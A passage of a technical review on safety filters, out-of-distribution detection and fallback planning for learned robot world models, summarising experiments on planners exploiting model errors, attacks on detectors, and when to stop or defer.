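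In the last test, a real arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data contained 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that didn't touch the tower. Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 attempts that had ended in a collapse, with a filter that could override them. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and in 82% with LatentSafe, even though LatentSafe had a stricter limit on the safety value. Since every replay came from a failed attempt, the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt attempts that would have succeeded. In a separate demonstration, a person controlling the arm could still tilt and pull the blocks freely until an action became risky.

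Seo and colleagues note that the calibration guarantee doesn't extend to the filter as a whole. The safety value is a learned approximation, and the method assumes the robot starts in a safe, familiar state. The filter can detect that a tower has an unfamiliar arrangement of blocks, but it can't protect that tower. Predictions may be wrong even for familiar transitions. And because the score leaves out randomness, it doesn't flag a familiar action that occasionally goes badly.

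### Newer latent safety filters

UNISafe either leaves an action alone or replaces it completely. Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025) warn in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that such abrupt switches can disrupt the task. A barrier function would allow smaller corrections, but they find that the safety values current latent filters learn are unsuitable for this. One reason is that the training data come only from the safety policy, so the values are inaccurate for the task policy's actions, which the filter has to correct.

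The set of known failures is also fixed once training ends. *AnySafe* (2025) instead lets the user specify a forbidden state with an image while the robot is running. During training, it treats any image from the dataset as a possible constraint. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) aims for the same flexibility with constraints expressed in language.

A filter can also be too cautious because the encoder merges safe situations with unsafe ones, as with the open doorway and the glass door. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how often this happens. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If the overlap is 30%, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least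 30 of every 100 safe transitions to stop every recorded unsafe one.

A trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell, so this minimum doesn't strictly apply to it, but the overlap can still be used to compare encoders. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs on a task in which a ball has to get past a block. The first trained a safety classifier on top of a finished world model. The second included the safety labels in the world model's training, an approach they attribute to UNISafe among others. The third used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. With all three calibrated to the same limit on missed dangers, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals.

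Looking further ahead doesn't help if the world model is wrong and the ensemble's predictions agree with it. *When World Models Lie* tests UNISafe on a car that enters a slippery patch, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. For a car that normally drives at 1 m/s, this would increase the radius of its tightest turn from 0.8 m to 1.2 m. If it were heading straight for an edge 1 m away, its predicted safety value would be 0.2, but it would end up 0.2 m past the edge. In the test, the ensemble's disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

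The filter proposed there uses the world model's recent errors to set the radius of a ball around the next predicted latent state, and acts on the lowest safety value inside that ball. On a simulated arm with a mismatched world model, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, while the new filter completed more runs. In tests where a real arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin and camera images sometimes reached the world model late, the new filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best earlier one. Searching the ball raised the computing time per step from about 17 to 40 milliseconds.

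## Can a bad plan look familiar to the detector?

When a planner compares plans, the OOD detector scores the world model's predicted states, and a wrong prediction can look ordinary. In one predicted sequence, a car heading for an obstacle jumped to a safe place. The plan would end in a crash, but the predicted state looks familiar and passes the check.

Even a perfect detector would make this mistake, because the predicted state is familiar. Scoring predictions works only if wrong predictions tend to look unfamiliar, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that. A wrong prediction can look familiar because the model responds too weakly to actions, because the planner's search has settled on a plan that exploits the model's errors, or because an attacker has made it look that way.

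### A model that barely responds to steering

*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied weak responses on a simulated car like the one used to test UNISafe. The world model learned from camera images of trips that avoided a round obstacle.

These recordings contain many states near the obstacle but little variety in steering there. A car that steered towards the obstacle usually hit it, and the dataset leaves out such trips. The car's position therefore already indicates which way it will turn, so the model can predict the recorded trips accurately without learning what steering does. Steering has the same effect everywhere, and at full lock it changes the car's heading by 3.6 degrees per step. When the steering was varied near the obstacle, the model's predictions changed much less than the real outcomes did, and the gap grew as the steering moved away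 from the recorded values.

*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) gives a more general reason for such weak responses. Training measures the prediction error only for the recorded action, whereas planning compares that action with alternatives.

Yu and colleagues then took recorded states near the obstacle, gradually changed the steering, and computed three OOD scores. The average distance to the nearest training states never reached the threshold, however unusual the steering became. Ensemble disagreement rose on average, but in some states it fell as the steering became more unusual. The ensemble's ten networks were trained to imitate the world model's predictions, so they could share its weak response. Flow matching reacted most strongly but still accepted some dangerous actions.

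### When does a weak response hide an error?

Yu and colleagues also prove a condition under which the detector must miss errors. Take one state and one recorded action, and let *d* be the distance between that action and another one the planner is considering. The condition uses these quantities:

- *m*: the real next state, after encoding, changes by at least *md*.
- *L*: the predicted next state changes by at most *Ld*, where *L* is smaller than *m*.
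- *K*: the OOD score changes by at most *K* times the change in the predicted state.
- γ: the score for the recorded action is below the threshold by this amount.
- ε₀: the prediction error for the recorded action.
- *E*: the size of error that the detector ought to catch.

If the first two bounds hold for all actions up to a distance *r*, the detector accepts every action with

(*E* + ε₀)/(*m* − *L*) < *d* ≤ min{*r*, γ/(*KL*)}

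even though its prediction error is larger than *E*.

The score can rise by at most *KLd*, so it can't pass the threshold until *d* exceeds the upper limit, γ/(*KL*). The real state moves by at least *md* and the prediction by at most *Ld*. They may start ε₀ apart, which can cancel part of the difference, so the error is at least (*m* − *L*)*d* − ε₀. This exceeds *E* once *d* is above the lower limit.

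For example, let *m* = 1, *L* = 0.2, *K* = 1, γ = 0.2, ε₀ = 0.05 and *E* = 0.35, with *r* at least 1. The lower limit is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the upper limit is 0.2/0.2 = 1. The detector accepts every action that differs from the recorded one by more than 0.5 but at most 1, and each of these actions has an error above 0.35. At a distance of 1, the error is at least 0.75.

The table shows how the range changes with the model's response *L*, if *r* is at least 2.

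| Model's response *L* | Lower limit | Upper limit | Guaranteed misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 2 | From 0.44 to 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | From 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.67 | From 0.57 to 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | None |

The range disappears once *L* reaches 1/3, although the model still responds only a third as strongly as the real system. Even then, the detector may miss errors, because the condition identifies only the cases where a miss is certain.

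More accurate predictions for the recorded actions don't help, because reducing ε₀ to 0 widens the range of guaranteed misses by moving its lower limit from 0.5 to 0.44. Including the action in the score can help, because the score can then rise even if the prediction stays the same. This fits UNISafe's comparison, in which a density over states and actions recognised more unsafe states than a density over states alone.

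### Training the model to respond

The remedy is an extra term in the world model's training loss. Let *S* be the sum of the squared slopes of the predicted state with respect to the action, so that *S* is zero if the action makes no difference. The extra term is

max{0, *g* − *S*}

It penalises responses weaker than a target *g*, which was 8 for the car, and has no effect on stronger ones.

Yu and colleagues apply the term only to the 30% of recorded transitions closest to their neighbours. A stronger response in sparse regions could amplify the model's errors there. They introduce the term halfway through training, and it raised total training time for the car from 23.1 to 27.6 hours.

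The recordings don't show what the other actions would have done, so the model can't learn their correct outcomes from the term. The term makes the prediction change, possibly in the wrong direction. A wrong prediction can help the detector if it no longer resembles the recorded states, but it doesn't help the planner find a good action.

In the tests, a controller chose commands at random, and a filter replaced those that the detector flagged. The table shows the share of runs without a collision for the simulated car and for a real four-legged robot. The robot's world model learned from 60 minutes of data in which a person drove the robot without a collision.

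| OOD score | Car, ordinary model | Car, extra term | Robot, ordinary model | Robot, extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 60% | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Flow matching | 91% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 38% | 44% | 15% | 75% |

The extra term improved all six results, but the choice of score mattered more. Flow matching with the ordinary model did better than either other score with the extra term. The car results come from 200 runs each, so the ensemble's gain of 6 points there could be chance. The paper gives 50 runs for each robot result, but the ensemble's 15% and 75% must come from a different number of runs, because neither is a whole number of runs out of 50. On the robot, the ensemble also used a filter that looks several steps ahead, as UNISafe does, and that filter replaced more than half of all commands.

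Training the model to make actions easy to recover from pairs of consecutive states was less effective than adding the extra term. With nearest-neighbour distance, the better of two versions reached 62% on the car, compared with 80% for the extra term. A model can make the recorded actions easy to recover without responding strongly to other actions.

### How strict should the threshold be?

Yu and colleagues also tested a block-pulling task like the one used for UNISafe. They trained both the task policy and the filter inside the world model. The second column shows the share of familiar inputs that the threshold is meant to accept, so a lower figure means a stricter filter. Each row covers 1,000 runs, and the completed share is what remains after subtracting failed and unfinished runs.

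| World model | Accepted | Failed | Unfinished | Completed | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 11.8% | 1.3% | 86.9% | 15.4% |
| Extra term | 80% | 4.6% | 15.7% | 79.7% | 32.2% |
| Extra term | 90% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 90.0% | 19.9% |
| Extra term | 95% | 8.5% | 0.7% | 90.8% | 10.0% |

Tightening the threshold from 90% to 80% hardly reduced failures but tripled unfinished runs. At 95%, the model with the extra term had fewer failures, unfinished runs and overridden actions than the ordinary model at 90%. A more responsive model can therefore allow a looser threshold.

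Part of this gain may come from better task policies, since a separate policy was trained with each world model. With the same policy throughout, failures fell from 24.3% without a filter to 19.6% with the ordinary model and 15.0% with the extra term.

The target *g* needs tuning too. Raising it from 8 to 12 increased the failure rate from 4.7% to 12.8%, slightly above the ordinary model's 11.8%. Tuning *g* this way requires counting failures, which is easy in a simulator but expensive with a real robot.

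### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Another remedy is to record more varied actions. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, retrained the prediction part of an existing world model on three datasets of 100,000 steps each. One covered the workspace evenly, one contained only successful demonstrations, and one contained demonstrations with random noise added to the actions.

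The researchers then changed an action slightly in the simulator and compared the real change in the outcome with the predicted change. Their measure divides the size of the error in the predicted change by the size of the real change. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that ignores the action scores 1.

The models trained on successful demonstrations and on noisy ones had similar errors in their predicted states. But the model trained on noisy demonstrations predicted the effect of a changed action about 16% better in the cube-pushing task and about 48% better in the peg-insertion task. The model trained on the even sweep did worst on both measures, probably because the sweep spread the data too thinly.

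Unlike the extra loss term, noisy demonstrations show the model real outcomes of unusual actions. But they require new recordings, and noise near an obstacle can cause collisions. Gaggar and colleagues also do not establish how much planning improves when the model responds better to actions.

### When the search finds the model's errors

A model that responds well to actions still makes mistakes, and a longer search can find them. This happened on the Wall task, where CEM's success fell from 56% to 39%. Tian and colleagues call a plan "adversarial" if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but the real rollout doesn't. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to make a classifier give the wrong answer. As an illustration, they optimised a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99.

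Searching for longer made predicted costs less reliable for comparing plans. After 10 iterations on Wall, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. After 20 iterations, only 44% did, so the planner was choosing mostly by the model's errors.

Tian and colleagues tested whether a detector could pick out the adversarial plans afterwards. They took problems that CEM had already solved at an earlier iteration and measured how well different scores separated later plans that failed from those that still worked. The table shows the AUROC for each score.

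| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end to the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other OOD scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the recorded range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three rows use only the model's predictions. The planner optimises every plan until its predicted end state resembles the goal, which is an ordinary scene, so good and bad plans end in similar predicted states. The planned actions are slightly more informative on Wall, where the bad plans contain unusually large movements, but on Cube only 3% of the actions are outside the recorded range.

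Jia and colleagues report that two world models trained on real robot data also gave bad plans better scores than working ones in a simulated kitchen. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) describes a pushing task in which running a single search for 12 updates instead of 4 produced a plan with a better score, but the task failed.

Accurate uncertainty estimates may not solve the problem either. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a model's confidence can be right on average but wrong for the plans that a planner selects. If a model's predictions at 99% confidence are right 99% of the time, 1% of them are still wrong, and the search may concentrate on those.

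### Reading the actions back

A plan contains both actions and the states they are predicted to produce, so a planner can test whether the two agree. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) does this with an inverse-dynamics model, a network that infers the action between two consecutive states. If the inferred action differs from the planned one, the planner penalizes the plan.

Tian and colleagues adapt this idea to world models that predict only one state for every five actions. Many blocks of five actions can connect the same two states. For example, a robot that ends up 2 units to the right may have moved 2 units in the first step, 2 units in the last step, or 0.4 units in each step. The two states don't show which, so a network trained to infer the separate actions would do best by guessing 0.4 for each. Comparing that guess with the planned actions would penalise the first two plans even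 if the world model's prediction was correct.

The sum of the actions is 2 in all three cases, so the network learns to infer the sum instead. On TwoRoom, it explained 96% of the variation in the sums, while a network that inferred separate actions did no better than guessing their average. Tian and colleagues call their method the "round-trip check" because it goes from actions to predicted states and back. It works as follows:

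1. Train a small network on recorded frames to infer the sum of the actions between two states.
2. Apply it to each pair of consecutive states in a predicted rollout.
3. Compute the squared difference between each inferred sum and the planned sum.
4. Add the average difference, multiplied by a weight, to the plan's cost.

The earlier plans B and C have predicted costs of 4 and 1. If the average difference is 0.2 for B and 2 for C, a weight above 3/1.8 ≈ 1.7 makes the planner choose B. The check can rule out C without classifying it as bad in absolute terms, as long as C's weighted average difference exceeds B's by enough to outweigh the error in the predicted costs.

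The table shows success rates for plans executed without replanning. MPPI, a search method like CEM, averages all candidates, giving more weight to those with lower costs. "Lost problems" are those that, in runs without the check, an earlier plan solved but the final plan did not.

| World model and task | Planner | Lost problems | Planner alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
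| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| LeWorldModel, PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check helps most when the search fails on many problems. When failures are few, it brings no significant gain and may do harm, as on PushT with JEPA-WM. It also did little on Reacher, a two-joint arm. The method suits tasks where the effects of five actions add up, such as moving across a floor, but the effect of a motor's force also depends on how the arm is already moving.

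To test in advance whether a planner needs the check, a developer can run the planner on about 50 problems and execute the current plan after every iteration. Across 14 settings, the share of lost problems had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the gain from the check. The test requires resetting the environment to the same starting state dozens of times per problem, so it is much easier in a simulator than with a real robot.

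Replanning reduces the need for the check on Wall but not on Cube. When the agent could observe the result and plan again, the check raised success from 88% to 89% on Wall and from 70% to 81% on Cube. The Wall procedure also stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse.

### Does a weak detector still help inside the search?

On Wall, Tian and colleagues also penalised disagreement among five versions of the prediction network. This raised CEM's success rate from 39% with no penalty to 61%, compared with 76% with the round-trip check.

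The low AUROC values come from plans that the search had already optimised without any OOD penalty, so they don't prove that OOD scores are useless to a planner. A penalty applied from the first iteration changes which plans the search finds. The experiment shows that such a penalty can work for an ensemble, but it didn't test an autoencoder penalty inside the search like WM-VAE's.

However, adding a detector to the cost makes the search optimise against the detector as well. Suppose the detector misses 1% of bad plans. If the planner considers 1,000 bad plans and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is above 99.99%. The planner will choose that plan if its predicted cost is low enough. The round-trip check has the same weakness, although 30 full iterations of search didn't remove its advantage in these tests.

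### Wrong labels inside the data

The low AUROC on Wall has another explanation. Tian and colleagues traced the failures there to a fault in the released dataset. In the images, the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but the stored positions change by only one. The world model learned both rates, so it underestimates how much an action changes the position, and the search exploits this error by choosing actions that are too large.

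Correcting the stored positions and continuing to train the model raised success without any check from 39% to 82% and cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%. Continued training on the original positions reached only 42% success on a smaller set of 50 problems, so the gain came from the corrected labels.

An OOD score isn't designed to detect this kind of error. The wrong positions occur throughout the recordings, so a state with a wrong position looks familiar to the detector. A larger dataset with the same fault would make the model more confident in the same mistake. The round-trip check nearly matched the corrected model without using the correct labels, because the planned actions were inconsistent with the model's predicted states.

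But Tian and colleagues trace only the Wall failures to faulty labels, so the labels don't explain why the OOD scores on Cube reached no more than 0.63.

### Predictions that are consistent but wrong

A plan can fail even when it agrees with the world model's prediction. Suppose someone has put a shelf across a corridor, and the model leaves it out of its predictions because no recording contains a shelf there. The planner proposes moving 2 units forward, and the model predicts a position 2 units ahead in an empty corridor. The predicted state is familiar, it changes with the action, and the inferred movement matches the planned one, but the robot hits the shelf.

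The extra loss term makes it harder for an unusual action to produce the same prediction as a recorded one, and the round-trip check catches plans whose actions don't fit their predicted movements. Neither remedy gives the model information about an obstacle that isn't in the recorded data.

The round-trip check also depends on the data used to train its network. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *ATM* that a world model's predictions can contain traces of each action that don't occur in real transitions. They trained one network to recover actions from real transitions and another to recover them from predicted ones, then tested each on both. In several models, the network trained on predictions worked well on predictions but much worse on real transitions.

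Making actions easier to recover from predictions is therefore not enough. On Cube, an extra training objective for this purpose reduced the recovery error on predictions from 0.37 to 0.11 but raised planning success only from 74% to 78%. An objective that made actions easier to recover from real transitions raised success to 84%. The difference didn't appear on simpler tasks, where both objectives gave success rates above 90%. Tian and colleagues get some protection against this problem by training their network on real frames rather than on the model's own predictions.

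A second test of whether the plan reaches the goal has a similar limit. In a PushT example from *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026), CEM found a plan with a lower predicted cost than an expert's, but its largest action was 2.32 times the expert's largest. The paper's planner also converts the predicted latent state into physical quantities, so a plan has to match the goal both as a latent state and as a physical description.

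This planner raised the average success on four tasks from 77.5% to 94.8%. It also uses a different search method, starts from a learned guess and limits the actions, so the second comparison may account for only part of the gain. Both comparisons use the same predicted state, so if that state wrongly shows the robot at the goal, both can indicate a match. Pham and Bera say that matching the goal doesn't guarantee that a plan stays within the data.

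### Deliberate attacks on the world model

An attacker can cause the same kinds of failure on purpose. The survey by Wang and colleagues follows attacks through the whole system, from the training data and camera images to the choice of plan:

- Altered training data can teach a model to leave a visible object out of its predictions.
- Altered images can give the planner the wrong starting state, so even an accurate model predicts from the wrong place.
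- Altered images can also change which of several plans appears best.
- In models that produce actions and predictions together, an attack can change the actions while the predicted future stays almost the same.

The last case is especially hard for a detector that scores only predicted states, because there is almost no change to detect. According to the survey, this experiment didn't test an independent safety monitor, so it doesn't show that such a monitor would fail.

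Some attacks on related control systems also aim to avoid detection. The monitors in these systems compare each sensor reading with the expected one and raise an alarm if the difference is too large. The survey describes an attack that makes the estimated state increasingly wrong while keeping this difference small, so the actual and expected readings agree even though both are wrong.

*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) tested image attacks on four world models and found that the effects spread to planning and evaluation. It recommends encoders less sensitive to small image changes. Its attacks generally assume full access to the model and full knowledge of the environment, so they don't show how easily an outsider could attack a deployed robot.

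The evidence for physical harm is also limited. Many of the attacks in the survey took place in simulation. In one study with real sensor data, objects placed near a parked vehicle changed the predicted motion and the resulting plans, but no vehicle carried out those plans. In another system, corrupting the predicted future had little effect on behaviour because the chosen actions hardly depended on it.

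### Attacks on the detector itself

A detector is usually a learned function too, so an attacker can look for inputs that mislead it. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) defines robustness as the ability to recognise OOD inputs even after an attacker has altered them to avoid detection. AUROC on unaltered OOD images doesn't measure this.

*TriScore* (2026) reports results for a detector attached to image classifiers, with its threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images. When the attacker ignored the detector, between 16% and 77% of the altered images were both misclassified and undetected, depending on the classifier. When the attacker also targeted the detector, the share rose to between 86% and 99%.

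However, avoiding the detector can make an attack less effective. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested a detector that checks whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly. The detector's AUROC was 0.80 when the attacker ignored it but fell to 0.09 when the attacker targeted it, because the classifier's answers had become more stable on the altered images than on ordinary ones. But fewer of these images misled the classifier, and the attacker rarely fooled both the classifier and the detector at once.

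These two results show why a test against attackers who ignore the detector is weak evidence of security, though their percentages don't carry over to planners because they come from image classifiers. The remedies in the car, block and Wall experiments address errors that arise during ordinary planning. Those experiments weren't designed as security tests, and the published results don't establish protection against an attacker who also targets the detector or the round-trip check.

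An attacker's false camera image can pass both safeguards if it looks familiar. The world model may respond correctly to every action from the false starting state, and the actions may match the predicted movements. Detecting the mistake requires information that the attacker hasn't altered, so Wang and colleagues recommend comparing camera images with other sources, such as motion sensors, maps and contact sensors, before the system combines them into one state.

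## When should the planner stop, turn back or ask for help?

If a predicted rollout enters an unfamiliar region, the planner can choose another plan before the robot moves. But the robot may already be in one because a sensor has failed, the floor has become slippery or someone has pushed it. Safety filters that override actions in advance rely on a familiar starting state, so they offer little protection here. Every candidate plan also starts where the world model may be wrong. The planner can still stop, switch to a backup controller, return to familiar states, or ask a person or a more capable agent to take over. These are all forms of deferral, in which the planner gives up its own choice.

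Detection is easier here in one respect, because the detector scores what the sensors measure instead of what the model predicts, so a wrong prediction that looks familiar can't mislead it. A gap between the predicted and measured states is also a useful warning sign. But the alarm has to come early enough for the planner to respond, and each false alarm wastes time.

### When is deferring worth the cost?

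Let *p* be the probability that the robot will fail if the planner stays in control, given the current OOD score. Let *F* be the cost of a failure and *D* the cost of deferring. The planner should defer when

*pF* > *D*, or equivalently *p* > *D*/*F*

Suppose calling an operator costs $10. If a failure would cause a $2,000 collision, the robot should call whenever the probability of failure exceeds 0.5%. For a $20 spill, the threshold rises to 50%.

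An OOD score is not a probability of failure, and even a good detector's alarm can be weak evidence. Suppose 1% of situations are OOD, and the detector flags 95% of those but also 5% of familiar ones. In 10,000 situations, this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct. Familiar situations are so much more common than OOD ones that wrongly flagging 5% of them produces the other 495 alarms. Catching every OOD situation would raise the share of correct alarms only to 17%, while flagging 1% of familiar situations instead of 5% would raise it to 49%.

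An alarm that is right 16% of the time can still be worth acting on. Suppose half of all OOD situations end in failure and familiar ones never do. The probability of failure is then 8% after an alarm and 0.03% without one. The robot should ignore the alarms if failure means the $20 spill, but call the operator after every alarm if it means the $2,000 collision, even though nothing would have gone wrong in 92% of those cases.

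The robot could also wait for a second alarm before it defers, though this delays its response. If the detector's errors were independent from one step to the next, 78% of double alarms would be right. But a dim corridor that causes one false alarm will probably cause another, so the gain is smaller.

### How quickly do detectors react?

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, measured accuracy and delay on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that a trained policy has to land. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights, then tested them on nine kinds of anomaly, with 20 flights for each kind and the fault starting at step 166 of 500.

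Some scores rise towards the end of every flight, even a normal one. A detector based on how fast similar trajectories drift apart had an AUROC of 0.90 for telling late, faulty steps from early, normal ones, but 0.54 for telling each faulty step from the same step of a normal flight. The table uses the fairer same-step comparison and averages over the nine anomalies. The false-alarm column assumes a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps, whereas the delay uses each detector's own threshold. A delay of 334 steps means that the detector raised no alarm before the flight ended.

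| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of a dynamics ensemble (PEDM) | 0.87 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent steps | 0.84 | 38% | 49 |
| Density estimate | 0.73 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.72 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.71 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.65 | 74% | 109 |
| Drift between similar trajectories | 0.54 | 74% | 262 |
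| Accumulated deviation (CUSUM) | 0.50 | 81% | 146 |

PEDM was the most accurate detector but also the slowest to raise an alarm. Its threshold is the highest error on held-out normal data, so faulty steps often score above normal ones without triggering an alarm. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. The delays therefore depend on how each threshold was chosen as well as how good the detector is.

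The false-alarm rates are also much higher than the 5% in the earlier example. With 38% false alarms and 1% of situations OOD, only about 2.5% of alarms would be right. But these averages combine very easy anomalies with very hard ones:

| Anomaly | Best AUROC | Delay of that detector | Shortest delay of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing readings | 0.998 | 1 | 1 |
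| Readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | 0.997 | 0 | 0 |
| Stuck engine command | 0.92 | 45 | 32 |
| Movements scaled up | 0.93 | 297 | 27 |
| Movements scaled up gradually | 0.87 | 326 | 81 |
| Delayed readings | 0.70 | 323 | 73 |
| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | 0.64 | 334 | 146 |

Broken sensors are easy to detect when their readings become implausible. Delayed readings are much harder to detect because each one shows an ordinary state, but arrives late. The quickest detector for delayed readings had an AUROC of only 0.53, so its early alarms were barely better than guesses. For the fault tied to the main engine, the most accurate detector did not raise an alarm in time on any flight.

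Small changes in the physics are also hard to detect. PEDM's AUROC was 0.61 when the fault made each movement 15% larger, and it reached 0.93 only when movements were 120% larger. Mittag and colleagues added the sensor faults to recordings of finished flights, so the policy never acted on the faulty readings. All the results come from one task and one policy.

Computing many statistics at every step can be slow. DEXTER, an earlier detector, computes 794 for each state variable over a window of recent steps. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, reduce these to two, using a window of ten steps:

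- the mean of the ten values
- the similarity *s* exp(−*d*/σ²), where *d* is the sum of the squared differences between the newest value and the other nine, and *s* and σ are constants

A lasting shift changes the mean, while a sudden jump lowers the similarity. For example, if nine values are 1 and the newest is 2, *d* is 9. With *s* = 1.5 and σ = 3, the similarity then falls from 1.5 to 0.55. For each state variable, an isolation forest turns the mean and similarity into a score. The forest is a set of random decision trees that separate unusual inputs from the rest after only a few splits. The detector then averages the scores over all variables.

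DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. In 24 tests with noise that carried over from step to step, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 and tied in one. In 20 tests with altered actions, body mass or outside forces, it had a higher AUROC in only three and tied in five. PEDM was far better at detecting severe changes to the actions of a simulated arm, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 against 0.65 to 0.72 for DEEDEE. In the LunarLander results, a learned dynamics model was also best at detecting changes in the physics. The comparison does not cover detection delay.

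The noise tests also show why a detector's score can't be used by itself as the *p* in the decision rule. In a task where a cart balances a pole, DEEDEE's AUROC was 0.90 for sensor noise that lowered the total reward by 1% and 0.93 for noise that halved it, so the nearly harmless noise was almost as easy to detect as the serious noise. To estimate *p*, a developer has to record how often the robot fails at each level of the score.

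### Stopping in a safe place

An emergency stop can be dangerous too. A drone that lands as soon as its camera fails may come down on a busy road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) therefore requires the planner to have a safe way out at all times.

Their method assumes that some simple measurements stay accurate when the camera system fails, such as the speed from a wheel sensor. It also needs a recovery set, a group of states in which a controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely using only those measurements. For the drone, this could be resting on the ground away from the road with its motors off. At each step, the system does the following:

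1. Check the OOD score of the camera image.
2. If there is no alarm, compute a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same action. The fallback plan must reach the recovery set despite any disturbance or camera error within set limits.
3. Execute the shared first action.
4. If there is an alarm, ignore the camera and follow the rest of the last fallback plan.
5. After reaching the recovery set, stay there.

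Because both plans share their first action, the robot can still follow the fallback plan if the alarm comes one step later.

For example, a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs *v*²/2 metres to stop from a speed of *v*. If its camera-based estimate of the distance to a wall can be off by 0.5 m, the estimate must be at least 2.5 m at 2 m/s, but only 1 m at 1 m/s. The robot therefore has to slow down near walls even while the camera works. If an alarm comes one second late at 2 m/s, the robot travels another 2 m before braking. The method's safety guarantee requires the alarm to come no later than the first camera error above 0.5 m.

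In a simulation, the drone had to cross a road. With the fallback-safe planner, it kept a landing site on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed once it could reach a site on the far side. With a planner that looked for a landing site only after the camera failed, the drone came down on the road. Both planners had a perfect fault detector, so this test shows only the value of planning ahead.

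The next test used a real detector on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The camera network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and its estimates became unreliable in heavy weather. An autoencoder's reconstruction error served as the OOD score, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 100 runs and tested the system on 900 more. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs the system stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

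Alarms were right so often partly because faults were common. The detector produced almost no false alarms even when calibrated to miss at most 5% of faults. That calibration requires at least 20 recorded faults, so at least a fifth of the 100 calibration runs must have contained one. At an airport with clear skies on 99 days out of 100, a larger share of the stops would be unnecessary.

### Returning to familiar states

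Stopping ends the task, and the planner in this method can't take over again. If a push or a small mistake caused the problem, the robot may be able to return to familiar states and continue. *Back to the Manifold* (Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) does this for a robot arm by moving it toward states where the data is denser.

They train an encoder *E* so that an action has the same effect in latent space as in the real world. If the action *a* moves the gripper 2 cm to the left, the latent state should also move by *a*:

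*E*(next image) = *E*(image) + *a*

A second network estimates the density ρ(*z*) of the demonstrations. The gradient of ρ points towards more familiar states, and because of how the encoder works, it is also a direction in which the arm can move. The recovery action is this gradient times a constant. The robot executes a weighted average of the recovery action and the action of its usual policy, which imitates the demonstrations. The weight of the usual policy is

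1/(1 + exp(−(ρ(*z*) + 2)/0.5))

An ordinary density is never negative, so this formula would always give the usual policy at least 98% of the weight. The program therefore probably uses the logarithm of the density. The logarithm also makes the recovery stronger far from the data. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the density's slope is 0.24 at a distance of 1 but 0.000007 at a distance of 5, so the arm would hardly move there. The slope of the log density increases from 1 to 5 over the same range.

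The table shows how often the arm completed each task.

| Task | Usual policy | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cylinder and drop it into a larger one | 25% | 55% |
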